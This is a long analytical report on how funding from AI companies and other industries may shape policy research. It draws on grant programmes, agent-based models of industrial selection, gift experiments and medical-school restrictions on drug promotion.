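| 49 AI ethics authors, any tie | 32 of 33 | 97% | 65–98% |

The shares calculated from known cases are probably too high. One line about a Google award on a sparse website is enough to count a professor as funded, but counting one as unfunded requires a CV that looks complete, so professors without company money are more likely to be classed as unknown. Abdalla and Abdalla also treated published CVs as complete, which could make the shares too low because they would have missed any award that a professor left out.

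At least 39% of the AI ethics authors had received direct company funding at some point, and at least 65% had some tie. Among those whose direct funding status is known, 58% had received it, the same share as among other AI faculty. So there is little sign here that companies sought out people who write about ethics. They seem to have funded AI researchers in general, many of whom have written something about ethics.

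The figures show that ties are common but not how strong they are. A small award counts the same as a grant that pays for a whole laboratory, and an internship long ago counts as a tie. Mohamed Abdalla has a tie under these rules because of an internship at Google, which the paper discloses. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that professors who need grants will feel pressure to adapt their work to what companies like. That is plausible, but they did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote. They also warned that other universities may differ, since company money is concentrated at elite ones.

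Company ties were also common in position papers and workshops on AI ethics. Of the 17 position papers on AI's social effects that Abdalla and Abdalla found in *Nature* and *Science*, ten had at least one author with a financial tie to one of the companies. At NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, all but one of the ethics workshops from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser with a current or recent company affiliation. The exception was about financial services and featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

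The project's name refers to Project Whitecoat, a covert effort by the tobacco company Philip Morris to find European scientists who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke. Abdalla and Abdalla compare the tobacco and technology industries at length. In 1954, when the public was worried about lung cancer, tobacco companies ran a full-page statement in more than 400 newspapers promising to cooperate with public health experts. They set up a research council, which by 1986 had provided more than $130 million for research that produced nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of this was good science, but most of the money went to subjects other than the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers often chose the projects, and they rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. In a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the council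 had supported.

Abdalla and Abdalla see the same four uses for technology companies' money: improving a company's image, influencing universities' decisions, steering research questions and finding sympathetic academics. The comparison is a useful guide to what to look for.

Abdalla and Abdalla's comparison with tobacco companies is much weaker as evidence about technology companies. Researchers know what tobacco executives intended because lawsuits forced the release of their internal documents, and there had been no similar release for technology companies. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that they cannot prove intent. They say they chose tobacco partly for the "negative gut reaction" it provokes, because computer scientists who read early versions had trusted peer review to prevent any bias. Their closest equivalent to an internal document is a report that Google told scientists to "strike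 a positive tone", but those scientists were Google employees, not grantees. Google itself has argued that funding discredits research, when it dismissed a critical group's work because a rival, Oracle, was paying for it.

### What companies pay for now

Google's main programme for policy research is the Digital Futures Fund, which Google.org set up with $20 million for think tanks and universities (Gosselink, 2023, *Launching the Digital Futures Project to support responsible AI*). A further $15 million brought the total to more than $35 million (Johnson, 2026, *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI*).

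Johnson gives the new grantees three themes: work and the economy, innovation and infrastructure, and security and governance. The descriptions are fairly optimistic. One covers the energy and infrastructure "required to power AI leadership", and another covers policies to "maximize workforce opportunity". None of them mentions Google's market power, copyright or privacy. A think tank could probably fit some of these topics under governance, but it would have to raise them itself.

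OpenAI's programme for universities is much larger than its programme for policy research. In *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025), OpenAI commits $50 million in grants, computing and access to its models to 15 institutions, including Harvard, Oxford and Sciences Po. Most of the examples it gives concern medicine, teaching or digitising old books, so the $50 million is not all policy funding, though some of it may support policy research. University of Michigan's *U-M, OpenAI launch partnership to expand AI research* mentions grants to faculty and lists AI's "societal implications" among the university's strengths. Michigan can also buy computing power from a provider of its choice, which ties it to OpenAI less closely than credits would.

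In August 2026 OpenAI announced 14 grants for policy projects, together worth $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for its models, according to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The grants average about $71,000 in cash, barely half of one Horizon fellow's salary, so an established think tank is unlikely to depend on one. Most of the money pays for research, but one grant will help the Council on Strategic Risks train national-security professionals, partly through contact with AI companies.

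The separate OpenAI Foundation also announced a $50 million fund that year, but it is for community groups. The foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026) explicitly excludes university research centres and think tanks from the fund.

Anthropic's programme is the largest of these by far. It began with awards of $10,000 to $50,000 plus $5,000 in credits, and Anthropic also organised policy symposia with Georgetown University and the London School of Economics. In July 2026 the company committed $200 million to a fund it describes in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026). Most projects will cost between $5 million and $30 million, and Anthropic will not directly fund anything below $1 million. Anthropic said it moved to larger grants partly because many small ones are difficult to manage.

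At that size, the fund would support between seven and 40 projects. A single $30 million project would cost almost as much as Google has committed to its whole fund since 2023. Individuals can't apply on their own, so the money will go to universities, research institutes and nonprofits, some of which may use it to hire many people. Dependence is a more realistic worry here than with OpenAI's small grants, especially if staff hope for a second round of funding.

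AI developers and a few prominent executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That is about five times Google's fund and slightly less than Anthropic's.

### How a call for proposals sets the questions

In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI proposed ways to share the benefits of AI and promised grants of up to $100,000 for work that "builds on these and related policy ideas". It invited others to refine, challenge or choose among its proposals.

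OpenAI's application form, *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026), told applicants to identify which of the company's proposals their work would "develop, evaluate, or challenge". OpenAI wanted "direct engagement with the ideas in our proposed industrial policy", rigorous methods, and questions that a project could answer. Applicants also had to explain why their questions mattered to "advancing a people-first approach to the transition to superintelligence".

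There is no reason to think the invitation to challenge was insincere. An economist who believed one of OpenAI's ideas would waste public money could have applied to test that, and nothing on the form favoured a positive result. But anyone with a question about something other than OpenAI's proposals had to attach it to one of them or look for money elsewhere. The requirement about superintelligence is also awkward for a researcher who doubts that it is coming, or who thinks governments should prevent it.

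This kind of influence starts before the company reads any applications. Some researchers look at the call and don't apply. Others adjust their question to fit, and may keep working on that version even if they don't win funding. The company then picks from the applications it receives. When the projects finish, the company's proposals are backed by cost estimates, legal analysis and prototypes, while rival ideas may be supported only by an essay. Even a report that rejects a proposal helps make it one of the options officials discuss.

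Among the 14 winners, the European Centre for International Political Economy will develop a framework for a "Right to AI", and a Brazilian mathematics institute will publish an evaluation of it. The phrase is presumably OpenAI's, since applicants had to name one of its proposals. Legislators might soon have two independent studies of a right to use AI but none of a right to refuse it.

OpenAI seems to have applied its rule loosely in other cases. Yonsei University will test whether AI can help assess the quality of oversight in South Korea's National Assembly, which has little to do with industrial policy. The Institute for Security and Technology will look for warning signs that AI systems are improving themselves out of control, and its findings could support stricter rules for OpenAI. None of the 14 project summaries describes a plan to challenge an OpenAI proposal, but some of the results,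 due in 2027, may well be critical.

Public research agencies set topics too, and a call with no topic would be hard to judge. Unlike those agencies, OpenAI sells the technology that these policies concern.

Anthropic's call is more open. Its fund will pay for tests of measures from the company's Economic Policy Framework, published in June 2026, and for research on "other open questions". Anthropic also welcomes ambitious proposals outside its five priorities. Some of the suggested research, such as comparisons of taxes on corporate profits, computing power and automation, could lead to policies that would cost the company money. Many of the projects will probably be randomised trials, which leave researchers less room to reach a convenient answer than policy essays do. Still, all five priorities are about helping society adjust to AI, so a study of whether governments should slow AI's spread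 would have to be proposed outside them.

### Grantees' politics and control over results

Companies have chosen grantees from across the political spectrum. OpenAI's American recipients include the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), the Progressive Policy Institute and the Tax Foundation. AEI, a conservative think tank, has a joint project with the liberal Urban Institute (Chalfant, 2026, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*). Google's first grantees included the Brookings Institution, the Carnegie Endowment and the free-market R Street Institute, according to ExecutiveGov. Its 2026 group includes the conservative American Compass and the Urban Institute.

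Because the companies fund think tanks on both the left and the right, they are unlikely to be trying to buy support for one party. This is weaker evidence that they aren't trying to buy support on AI policy, where think tanks on the left and right can agree with each other and with the companies. Funding both sides also gives a company allies in Washington whoever wins the next election. None of OpenAI's 14 grantees is a dedicated critic of the industry like the AI Now Institute. OpenAI may have turned such groups down, but it is just as possible that they never applied, because some critics refuse company money on principle.

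The companies have published little about who controls the results. OpenAI says that independent organisations should challenge assumptions, "including ours", and Anthropic wants its partners to share findings publicly at key stages. But OpenAI's call, Anthropic's research agenda and Google's announcement of its 2026 grants all leave out whether the company can see drafts, ask for changes or delay publication. The grant agreements may protect researchers on all these points, but a reader of the finished report cannot tell from the announcements.

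HIIG says on its current funding page, *Financing*, that its research directors, who hold academic posts elsewhere, set the agenda and that an international advisory board reviews it. HIIG also publishes a yearly breakdown of its grants.

### Anthropic's planned Public Benefit Fund

A much larger source of money may be coming. In October 2026 Anthropic announced plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, if its stockholders agree. Its board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by half above a set baseline (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Bailey (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Has Set Aside 5 Percent for the Public* that the first 5% would be worth about $100 billion at the roughly $2 trillion valuation Anthropic is reportedly targeting for its planned stock market listing. Bailey was writing for AEI, an OpenAI grantee.

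Nobody yet knows how much of this, if any, will pay for policy research. The recipients and governance were still undecided in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026). Anthropic has mentioned large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. It also cited job losses from AI, the subject of its research fund, as an example of a problem that may need "bolder approaches". If 1% of the $100 billion went to policy research, the field would receive $1 billion, which is five times the size of the Economic Futures Research Fund and about as much as Coefficient Giving is expected to spend on all AI safety work in 2026.

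Anthropic has promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, but the promise does not cover grants to think tanks, university centres or fellowships. The fund will be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, so its grants would count as company funding rather than philanthropy from an independent foundation. Anthropic chose this form because it allows different kinds of giving. It could also make the money harder to trace, because limited liability companies, unlike American private foundations, generally don't have to list their grants in public tax filings.

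The fund's wealth would rise and fall with Anthropic's share price. A research centre expecting more grants from the fund would therefore benefit if Anthropic did well, and could lose money if governments adopted rules that hurt the company.

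## Models of how funding can shift a field without persuading anyone

Many of the funders described so far say that they choose people or projects and then leave them alone. Even if that is always true, their choices could change what a whole field believes. Philosophers of science have used computer models to study how this might happen in research communities where every member is honest and reasons well.

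### The heart-rhythm drugs

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) presents the best-known of these models and begins with a medical disaster. In the late 1970s, some cardiologists hoped to prevent heart attacks with drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who first proposed the idea, warned that the drugs sometimes made the irregularity worse, and the research team around Harvard tested them by counting deaths. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic, and tested whether a drug made the heartbeat regular. Their tests took days or weeks, while counting deaths took years and cost far more.

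Drug companies chose to work with researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. They also arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate the drugs. During the 1980s the quicker test became the default, even among researchers without industry funding. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled their contracts with him. Morganroth used much the same methods in 1986 as he had in 1978, and could honestly say that the money had not changed his methods.

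A large randomised trial eventually measured deaths. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on two of the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). Doctors had already prescribed such drugs widely, and Holman and Bruner cite an estimate of tens or even hundreds of thousands of deaths.

Selection was only part of what happened. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* (Leefmann, 2021) draws on a fuller history by Holman, in which Morganroth used the position of chair to prevent critical discussion. Companies also published the same study in several journals and sometimes hindered the publication of contrary evidence. These tactics might have produced much of the consensus by themselves, and one reason to build a model is that it can leave them out.

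### Industrial selection, step by step

Holman and Bruner's model has 20 scientists, who repeatedly choose between giving patients a drug and giving them nothing. Giving nothing is better: it succeeds 50% of the time and the drug 45%. In each round the scientists try whichever option they currently think is better, and share their results with the colleagues they are connected to. They then update their beliefs by Bayes's rule:

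P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

H is a hypothesis about how well an option works, and E is the new data from the scientist and their colleagues. Belief in H rises if the data were more likely under H than overall. The rule does not include the source of a scientist's funding, so money cannot bias anyone's reasoning.

The scientists use different methods, so they record different success rates for the same drug. A scientist who counts regular heartbeats as successes will record more successes than one who counts survivors. The model draws each scientist's rate at random from a bell curve centered on the true rate, and a wider curve means more varied methods. The scientists also run different numbers of trials, starting at between 50 and 100 a round.

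The company funds scientist i if

p_i > p + T

where p is the drug's true success rate, p_i is the rate that the scientist's method records, and T is a threshold. With T at 3 percentage points, the company backs anyone whose method makes the drug appear to work more than 48% of the time. Funded scientists run more trials each round, so their colleagues see more data from methods that flatter the drug.

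Occasionally a scientist leaves and a newcomer replaces them. The newcomer copies the method of one of the remaining scientists, and is more likely to choose one with high output. If all 20 scientists ran 75 trials a round, each of the 19 who remained would have about a 5% chance of being copied. Paying for 100 extra trials by one scientist would raise that scientist's chance to about 11%.

Funding made the community less likely to settle on the better option, and larger amounts lowered the chance further. Funding had this effect only when scientists' methods varied, because otherwise the company had no methods to choose between. Variety did some harm even without funding, since some scientists' methods favoured the drug anyway.

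Holman and Bruner then added an independent funder, like a public science agency, that rewarded high output. This made matters worse, because the company's money had already raised the output of the scientists it favoured. The community did much better when the agency ignored company-funded trials in judging output, though a real agency might struggle to identify them.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that the company in this model knows in advance what each scientist's method will tend to find. They built a version with 100 scientists in which the company must learn this from results and makes half its choices at random while it learns. The company could still pull the community away from the truth. Adding a second funder who chose scientists at random weakened the effect.

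### How a small advantage grows

An invented example, not taken from these papers, shows how quickly such an advantage can build up. Two schools of thought start with equal numbers, and funding multiplies one school's growth relative to the other's by 1.5 each round. After n rounds its share of the field is

1.5^n / (1.5^n + 1)

| Rounds | Share of the funded school |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
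| 3 | 77% |
| 5 | 88% |

A funded school that started with a tenth of the field would have 46% of it after five rounds, even though nobody in either school had changed their mind.

Surveys that compare funded and unfunded people could miss much of an effect like this. In Holman and Bruner's model, the unfunded scientists also read the funded work and change their beliefs in response. If both groups' beliefs shift together, the gap between them may hardly change.

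### Selective sharing

A funder can also leave the research unchanged and choose which results policymakers see. In 1954 the tobacco industry's research committee sent a pamphlet emphasising favourable studies to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, call this "selective sharing" and model its effects.

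In their model, scientists test a new treatment that is slightly better than the old one. Policymakers start out sceptical and do no research themselves. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist. The propagandist sees every result and passes on real ones, but only those that make the new treatment look worse.

The policymakers weigh two possibilities: that the new treatment succeeds with probability 0.5 + ε, or with probability 0.5 − ε. Suppose a policymaker's belief in the higher figure is c, and a study reports s successes in n trials. By Bayes's rule the new belief is

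c / (c + (1 − c)X), where X = ((0.5 − ε) / (0.5 + ε))^(2s − n)

If more than half the trials succeed, X is below 1 and belief rises.

In another invented example, the treatment works 55% of the time (ε = 0.05), and five studies of ten patients each report 7, 6, 6, 5 and 4 successes. A policymaker who starts out 25% confident in the treatment becomes 53% confident after seeing all five studies. Seeing only the study with 4 successes would instead lower that confidence to 18%. If a scientist reports one of the studies with 6 successes and the propagandist passes on the one with 4, the two results cancel out and the policymaker stays at 25%.

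Weatherall and colleagues found that under many conditions the scientists reached the truth while the policymakers became almost certain of the opposite. Policymakers did better if they consulted more scientists, if the new treatment was much better than the old one, or if the studies were large. In the invented example, about 26% of ten-patient studies would wrongly favor the old treatment by showing fewer than five successes. With 1,000 patients per study, fewer than one in a thousand studies would wrongly favor it, and the propagandist would have almost nothing to send.

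Adding more scientists often left policymakers more misled if policymakers still listened to the same number of them, because more studies meant more misleading ones. A propagandist could also pay for research and publish only the convenient results. This worked best with many tiny studies, but it cost more than sharing other people's work and was often less effective. A funder could combine industrial selection with selective sharing by helping favourable researchers produce more, then publicising their findings.

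Policymakers can get a skewed picture even when nobody intends it. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reported one study from each side every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if the journalist had picked two studies at random.

### From possibility to evidence

These models show what could happen but don't measure how often it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* explains that simple models can show a mechanism is possible, but many philosophers want them checked against real data before anyone uses them to explain actual events. Results can also depend on a model's settings. Zollman, whose model Holman and Bruner adapted, found that scientists sometimes do better when they communicate less, but later work showed that this held mainly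 for hard problems, with few scientists and little data.

Weatherall and colleagues claim somewhat more for their own model, because historians have documented that tobacco companies used these tactics. That argument doesn't apply to AI policy, which has no comparable record.

### What the models suggest about AI policy

In AI policy, the assumptions and research habits that someone brings to a fellowship are the counterpart of a scientist's method. One applicant might forecast what future AI systems could do, while another studies how hospitals use current ones. If a programme prefers the forecaster, that person gets a paid year, a supervisor and introductions, publishes more, and a few years later helps to choose or supervise new fellows. Congressional offices that hire on experience would then act like the public agency in Holman and Bruner's model, rewarding people for an advantage that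 the fellowship gave them.

The objection about what the funder knows is weaker here. A drug company can't be sure what a study will find, but applicants for policy fellowships usually explain their interests in writing.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that industry influence on technology research is already well under way. They note that Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage users from sharing misinformation. This work may be sound, but it focuses more on what users do than on how the companies design their products. These examples don't show how different the field would have been without the companies' help.

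Selective sharing seems most likely to matter in congressional offices where only one person understands AI. That person may be fair-minded and still rely on the policy centres that can afford to send the most briefings.

These effects could also be weaker in AI policy because it has rival funders, whereas Holman and Bruner's model has one company with one aim. In the growth example, a rival who multiplied the other school's growth by 1.5 would cancel the advantage. A weaker rival, with a multiplier of 1.3, would hold the favoured school to 67% after five rounds instead of 88%.

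Having rival funders protects a field less on questions that none of them wants to ask. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) describes how the sugar industry funded research linking fat to heart disease while egg and dairy groups funded research linking sugar to it. Research on both sugar and fat had sponsors, but research on a cause that couldn't be blamed on any industry might have had none. Similarly, AI companies and safety-minded foundations could disagree about licensing while neither group funds much research on the harms of current systems.

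In the models, there is also one correct answer, which experiments can reveal. No experiment can settle how much economic growth a country should give up to reduce a small chance of catastrophe, because that is partly a question of values. Leefmann points out that even in medicine, the amount of evidence people should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. Funding could still make one answer to a question that is partly about values more common, but it would be hard to call the shift an error, and there would be no decisive trial to reverse it, as there was with the heart drugs.

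Finally, newcomers in Holman and Bruner's model always learn their methods from someone already in the field, but AI policy employers can also hire lawyers, economists or engineers who trained elsewhere. If employers replaced half the field after each round of the growth example with outsiders evenly split between the two schools, the favoured school's share would level off at about 59%. It would level off higher if employers asked people already in the field whom to hire, or if the outsiders took a funded course when they arrived.

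## Experiments on gifts and self-interest

In the models of industrial selection, money shifts a field without changing anyone's judgement. Laboratory experiments show that a benefit sometimes also changes the recipient's judgement, even when the giver asks for nothing and can't find out what the recipient did. But the benefits in these experiments are small, and there are good reasons to doubt that a year's salary works like a very large gift.

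### A gift from an interested party

Someone who accepts a gift from a company may favour it because they hope for more gifts, or because they learned something useful about its products. *You Owe Me* (Malmendier and Schmidt, 2017) describes an experiment that ruled out both explanations. It involved 740 undergraduates in Munich, according to the American Economic Association's summary, also titled *You owe me* (AEA, 2017). The figures below are from an earlier version with 356 students (Malmendier and Schmidt, 2012).

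One student, the decision maker, chose between two products on behalf of another student, the client. Each product was a lottery with two equally likely payoffs, such as 5 or 11 tokens for one product and 3 or 17 for the other. The decision maker earned a fixed 20 tokens a round for choosing in the client's best interest. Two more students played the producers. The one whose product was chosen earned 16 tokens and the other earned nothing.

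In each of 20 rounds, one producer received an extra token and could keep it or pass it to the decision maker, who would then get two tokens. The producer had to decide before seeing the products, so a gift gave no information about their quality. Producers never learned what the decision maker had chosen, and everyone changed partners after each round, so the decision maker had nothing to gain by returning the favour.

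Decision makers chose the client's preferred product 92% of the time in sessions without gifts and 64% of the time in sessions with gifts. The table shows how often they chose the product of the producer who could give a gift.

| This producer's product, by average payoff | Producer gave the gift | No gifts possible | Producer kept the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 68% | 34% | 21% |
| 2 tokens better | 93% | 92% | 56% |
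| Equal | 85% | 42% | 26% |
| 2 tokens worse | 47% | under 10% | almost never |
| 6 tokens worse | 49% | under 10% | almost never |

The overall figure without gifts is 34% rather than 50% because this producer more often had the worse product. A gift doubled that figure. In the bottom row, the other product was better for all clients, whatever their attitude to risk, yet about half of the decision makers who had received a gift still bought the worse one. Selection can't explain this, because the students got their roles at random.

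Almost all the decision makers strongly agreed afterwards that the producer wanted to influence them with the gift, and most disagreed that the producer was being nice. Nearly two-thirds admitted that the gifts had strongly affected their choices. Of these, 80% said that they felt more positive towards the giver or obliged to buy from them. The decision makers also estimated almost exactly how often they had served their clients well. So the gifts mostly changed what people did, while their beliefs about the products stayed accurate. The equivalent in Congress would be a fellow who recommends a donor's preferred policy while knowing that another would suit the senator better.

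Gifts had much less effect when a bad choice reduced decision makers' own earnings. In sessions with no client, where decision makers kept the payoff themselves, fewer than 5% bought the much worse product after a gift. In another version, clients could offer the decision maker a tenth of their profits. When clients made this offer, the gift did not help producers whose products were much worse. Most clients offered nothing, and their decision makers bought the giver's much worse product 67% of the time.

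Larger gifts did not work better. When Malmendier and Schmidt tripled the gift to six tokens, decision makers chose the giver's product 50% of the time instead of 68%. Producers gave the larger gift in 92% of cases, so recipients may have expected it and felt less grateful. The larger gift may also have made the motive more obvious and led some people to resist. The drop is fairly uncertain, and according to the summary of Schmidt's video *Why Do Decision Makers Reciprocate to Gifts?*, the size of the gift made little difference.

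Gift size mattered more in a field experiment by Armin Falk, which Malmendier and Schmidt cite. A charity sent letters to 10,000 potential donors. Including a small gift raised the frequency of donations by 17%, and including a large one raised it by 75%.

### Reading the same evidence from different sides

Self-interest can also change what people believe. Self-serving bias is the tendency to judge facts and fairness in one's own favour. Lawyers seem to have this bias, since their predictions about their own cases lean towards their side. But Spamann (2024) notes that lawyers choose which side to work for, so this evidence doesn't separate the effect of working for a side from the effect of choosing it. Experimenters can separate the two by assigning sides at random.

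In the best-known series of experiments, pairs of students read the same 27 pages about a motorcyclist who was suing a driver for $100,000. They had 30 minutes to settle as plaintiff and defendant, and both sides paid legal fees for every five minutes of delay. If they failed, they got the decision of a judge who had read the same material and awarded $30,560. Before bargaining, each student guessed the judge's award, with a small reward for accuracy. Plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as defendants' (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997, *Creating Convergence*). Pairs whose guesses were far apart were much less likely to settle.

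*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) reports an experiment that varied when students learned which side of a case they were on. According to Autor's *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), some students learned their side before reading the case, while others learned it only after they had read the case, guessed the award and said what settlement would be fair. The second group reached agreement more often. Their guesses couldn't favour a side they did not yet have, and learning their side later seems to have biased them less. The researchers had expected this because they thought it was easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate afterwards.

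Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Students who knew their side from the start again settled less often, but the effect was much smaller than in the original. A Bayesian analysis of the new data put most of the weight on there being no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still called the replication successful, which seems generous. One of their reasons was that the mechanism matched the original. Students who knew their side early gave more weight to the legal arguments that helped it, and this accounted for the whole difference in settlements.

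*Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) describes an earlier experiment whose evidence of role bias does not depend on this comparison. People with randomly assigned roles gave their own verdicts on a case instead of predicting a judge's, and their verdicts still leaned towards their assigned side.

Babcock and colleagues also found a way to reduce the bias. They paired 98 business students, and in about half of the 49 pairs, both students first wrote down the weaknesses of their own case. The average gap between the two sides' guesses was about $4,700 in these pairs, compared with $21,800 in the others. In these pairs, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others.

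Telling people about the bias did not help, because they expected their opponent to be biased but thought they themselves were immune. Doctors have similar beliefs about gifts. In a survey of medical residents that Malmendier and Schmidt cite, 39% thought drug companies' gifts affected their own prescribing, while 84% thought gifts affected other physicians.

### Pens and clipboards

Experiments with medical students come closer to professional training, but two of the most relevant ones are weaker than the Munich study.

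In *On Pens and Presents*, Dekker and de Craen divided a lecture hall at Leiden University down the middle. A researcher praised the students on one side, gave them pens and promised them yo-yos, then told the students on the other side that they had seemed less interested in earlier lectures and would get nothing. All 172 students then saw slides about animals' noses, some of which showed invented species. Of the 97 students with pens, 20 believed in at least one invented animal, compared with 4 of the 75 without.

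That is a fourfold difference, but the pens may explain little of it. Students whom a lecturer has just criticised might well be more suspicious of what the lecturer shows them next. The students had also chosen their own seats, so the two sides of the hall may have differed from the start.

Grande, Frosch and colleagues studied 352 third- and fourth-year students for *Effect of Exposure to Small Pharmaceutical Promotional Items on Treatment Preferences* (2009). The students attended the University of Miami, which allowed gifts from drug companies, or the University of Pennsylvania, which banned most of them. On randomly chosen days, students signed in on a clipboard with the logo of Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, and received their study number on Lipitor notepaper. On other days, both items were plain. The students did not know that the logos were part of the study.

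They then took an Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words and images when a brand shares a computer key with pleasant or unpleasant ones. A higher score meant a stronger automatic preference for Lipitor over Zocor, a rival drug.

| Students | Score with plain items | Score with Lipitor items |
|---|---|---|
| Miami, fourth year | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Penn, fourth year | 0.52 | 0.22 |
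| Miami, third year | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Penn, third year | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The logos made Miami's fourth-years like Lipitor more and Penn's like it less. Grande and colleagues think Penn's policy acted as a warning about marketing, so its students resisted when they saw a logo. In a follow-up survey, 67% of Penn students wanted their school to stop sales representatives from meeting students, compared with 18% at Miami. Third-years may have shown no effect because they had less clinical experience and had not yet formed opinions about the drugs.

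This explanation is plausible, but the schools differ in many other ways, and Grande and colleagues accept that they can't prove the policy was responsible. The finding also depends on small groups, since only 59 fourth-years at the two schools combined saw the logos. Across all 352 students the logos had no clear effect, and they did not change students' openly stated preferences in any group.

Warnings can also have mixed results. In *A follow-up study on the effects of an educational intervention*, medical students who had taken a course on drug promotion were more aware that trivial gifts could influence prescribing. They were also more confident that they could cope with promotion, although the course was meant to make them less confident.

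The Lipitor study tests whether seeing a brand changes people's attitudes. It may be relevant to gifts only by analogy, because borrowing a clipboard with a logo on it doesn't put anyone in the company's debt. For AI policy, the nearest equivalent would be a company's name on a fellowship or a lecture series. If the Penn result is real, a prominent name could turn sceptical students against the company.

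### From small gifts to salaries

Like the decision maker in Munich, a congressional fellow gets a fixed sum for making judgements on someone else's behalf and may have received a benefit from an interested party beforehand. But nobody in these experiments received a year's pay, and the Munich sessions lasted about an hour.

A salary may create less of a sense of obligation than its size suggests. Malmendier and Schmidt propose that a gift makes recipients care more about the giver to the extent that it exceeds what they expected. Fellows agree to their pay in advance and work full-time for it. An engineer who takes a pay cut to join Horizon may feel that the donor got a bargain. An undergraduate who unexpectedly gets $21,000 from GovAI to spend a summer on a topic of their choice has more reason to feel grateful, although the sum is much smaller.

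Fellows might return a favour even to a distant donor, since the students in Munich returned favours to anonymous strangers. But the students knew which choice would help the giver, whereas a Horizon fellow may not know who supplied the money or what that person thinks about export controls. Any gratitude probably goes to the programme's staff and mentors. It might make the fellow reluctant to criticise the programme but not affect their advice on a particular bill. A fellow whose post carries Google's name can more easily guess what the funder would want.

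The closest evidence on large sums comes from Uruguay, where Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito, cited by Malmendier and Schmidt, studied a large anti-poverty programme. Households that benefited were 21 to 28 percentage points more likely to favour the government that had introduced it. So substantial help from a distant giver can go along with a large difference in political opinion. Gratitude might explain this, but the households may instead have wanted the help to continue, or decided that a government which had helped them was a good one. Fellows could likewise want another grant, or come to think well of a foundation because they have seen its work up close.

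Policy views may be no safer from self-interest than product choices, even if people think about them for longer. In the simulated labour dispute in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), more background information made people's judgements of fairness more self-serving, perhaps because they had more to select from. AI policy also offers plenty of ambiguous evidence to select from. The bias was smaller after the two sides had bargained, so fellows who regularly deal with people who disagree with them may be better protected than those who mostly meet each other.

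A fellowship does not assign sides as explicitly as the bargaining experiments did, but fellows can still acquire a stake through their career plans. Someone who hopes to make a career of preventing AI catastrophes loses something if the risk turns out to be small, as does someone who wants a job at an AI company if the company turns out to be reckless. If the original result about timing is right, funding should matter most for people who receive it before they have read much. The cheap early stages of the pipeline, such as campus groups, would then matter more than the salaries in Congress. This is only a conjecture, given how weak the effect was in the replication.

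Fellows also have more to lose from a bad recommendation than the students in Munich did. When clients in the experiment could see each choice but couldn't punish a bad one, gifts had about the same effect overall. In Congress, colleagues and lobbyists may point out bad advice, and a fellow who wants a permanent job needs the host office's good opinion. This is a little like the profit-sharing version of the experiment, in which gifts no longer helped products that were much worse. But even with profit sharing, recipients chose the giver's product 61% of the time overall, so gifts still had a large effect when the products were close, as many of the policy choices that reach a senator are.

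For these reasons, the 34-point effect in Munich is a poor guide to the size of any effect on fellows. Any such effect seems likely to be much smaller, and it would be hard to detect in cohorts of a few dozen people.

The Munich results also complicate the comparison between fellows and rejected finalists. Decision makers chose a producer's product 34% of the time when gifts were impossible, but only 21% when that producer had kept the token. Comparing people who received a gift with people who were denied one gives a gap of 47 points, 13 of which come from the reaction to being denied. Rejected finalists could resent a funder in the same way, although a committee's polite refusal is less personal than a producer keeping the token. If they do, the comparison would make the fellowship look more influential than it was.

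## Medical schools that restricted drug-company contact with trainees

Medicine offers evidence about whole careers, unlike the laboratory experiments on gifts, which lasted about an hour. Drug companies have long bought meals and gifts for medical trainees. In the 2000s, many American medical schools and teaching hospitals restricted this, and researchers later studied what doctors who had trained there prescribed. Those trained under strict rules generally prescribed heavily marketed drugs less often, though the estimates vary a lot and there was no clear effect on prescriptions of one new drug.

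### How companies reach trainees

Drug companies send sales representatives to clinics and hospitals to promote their products, a practice known as detailing. The representatives often bring lunch, pens and free samples. Medical students meet them mainly in the later, clinical years of their degree, and residents, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty, meet them too. *Medical Students' Exposure to and Attitudes about the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Austad, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2011) cites a study in which 93% of third-year students had been asked or required by a superior to go to a sponsored lunch.

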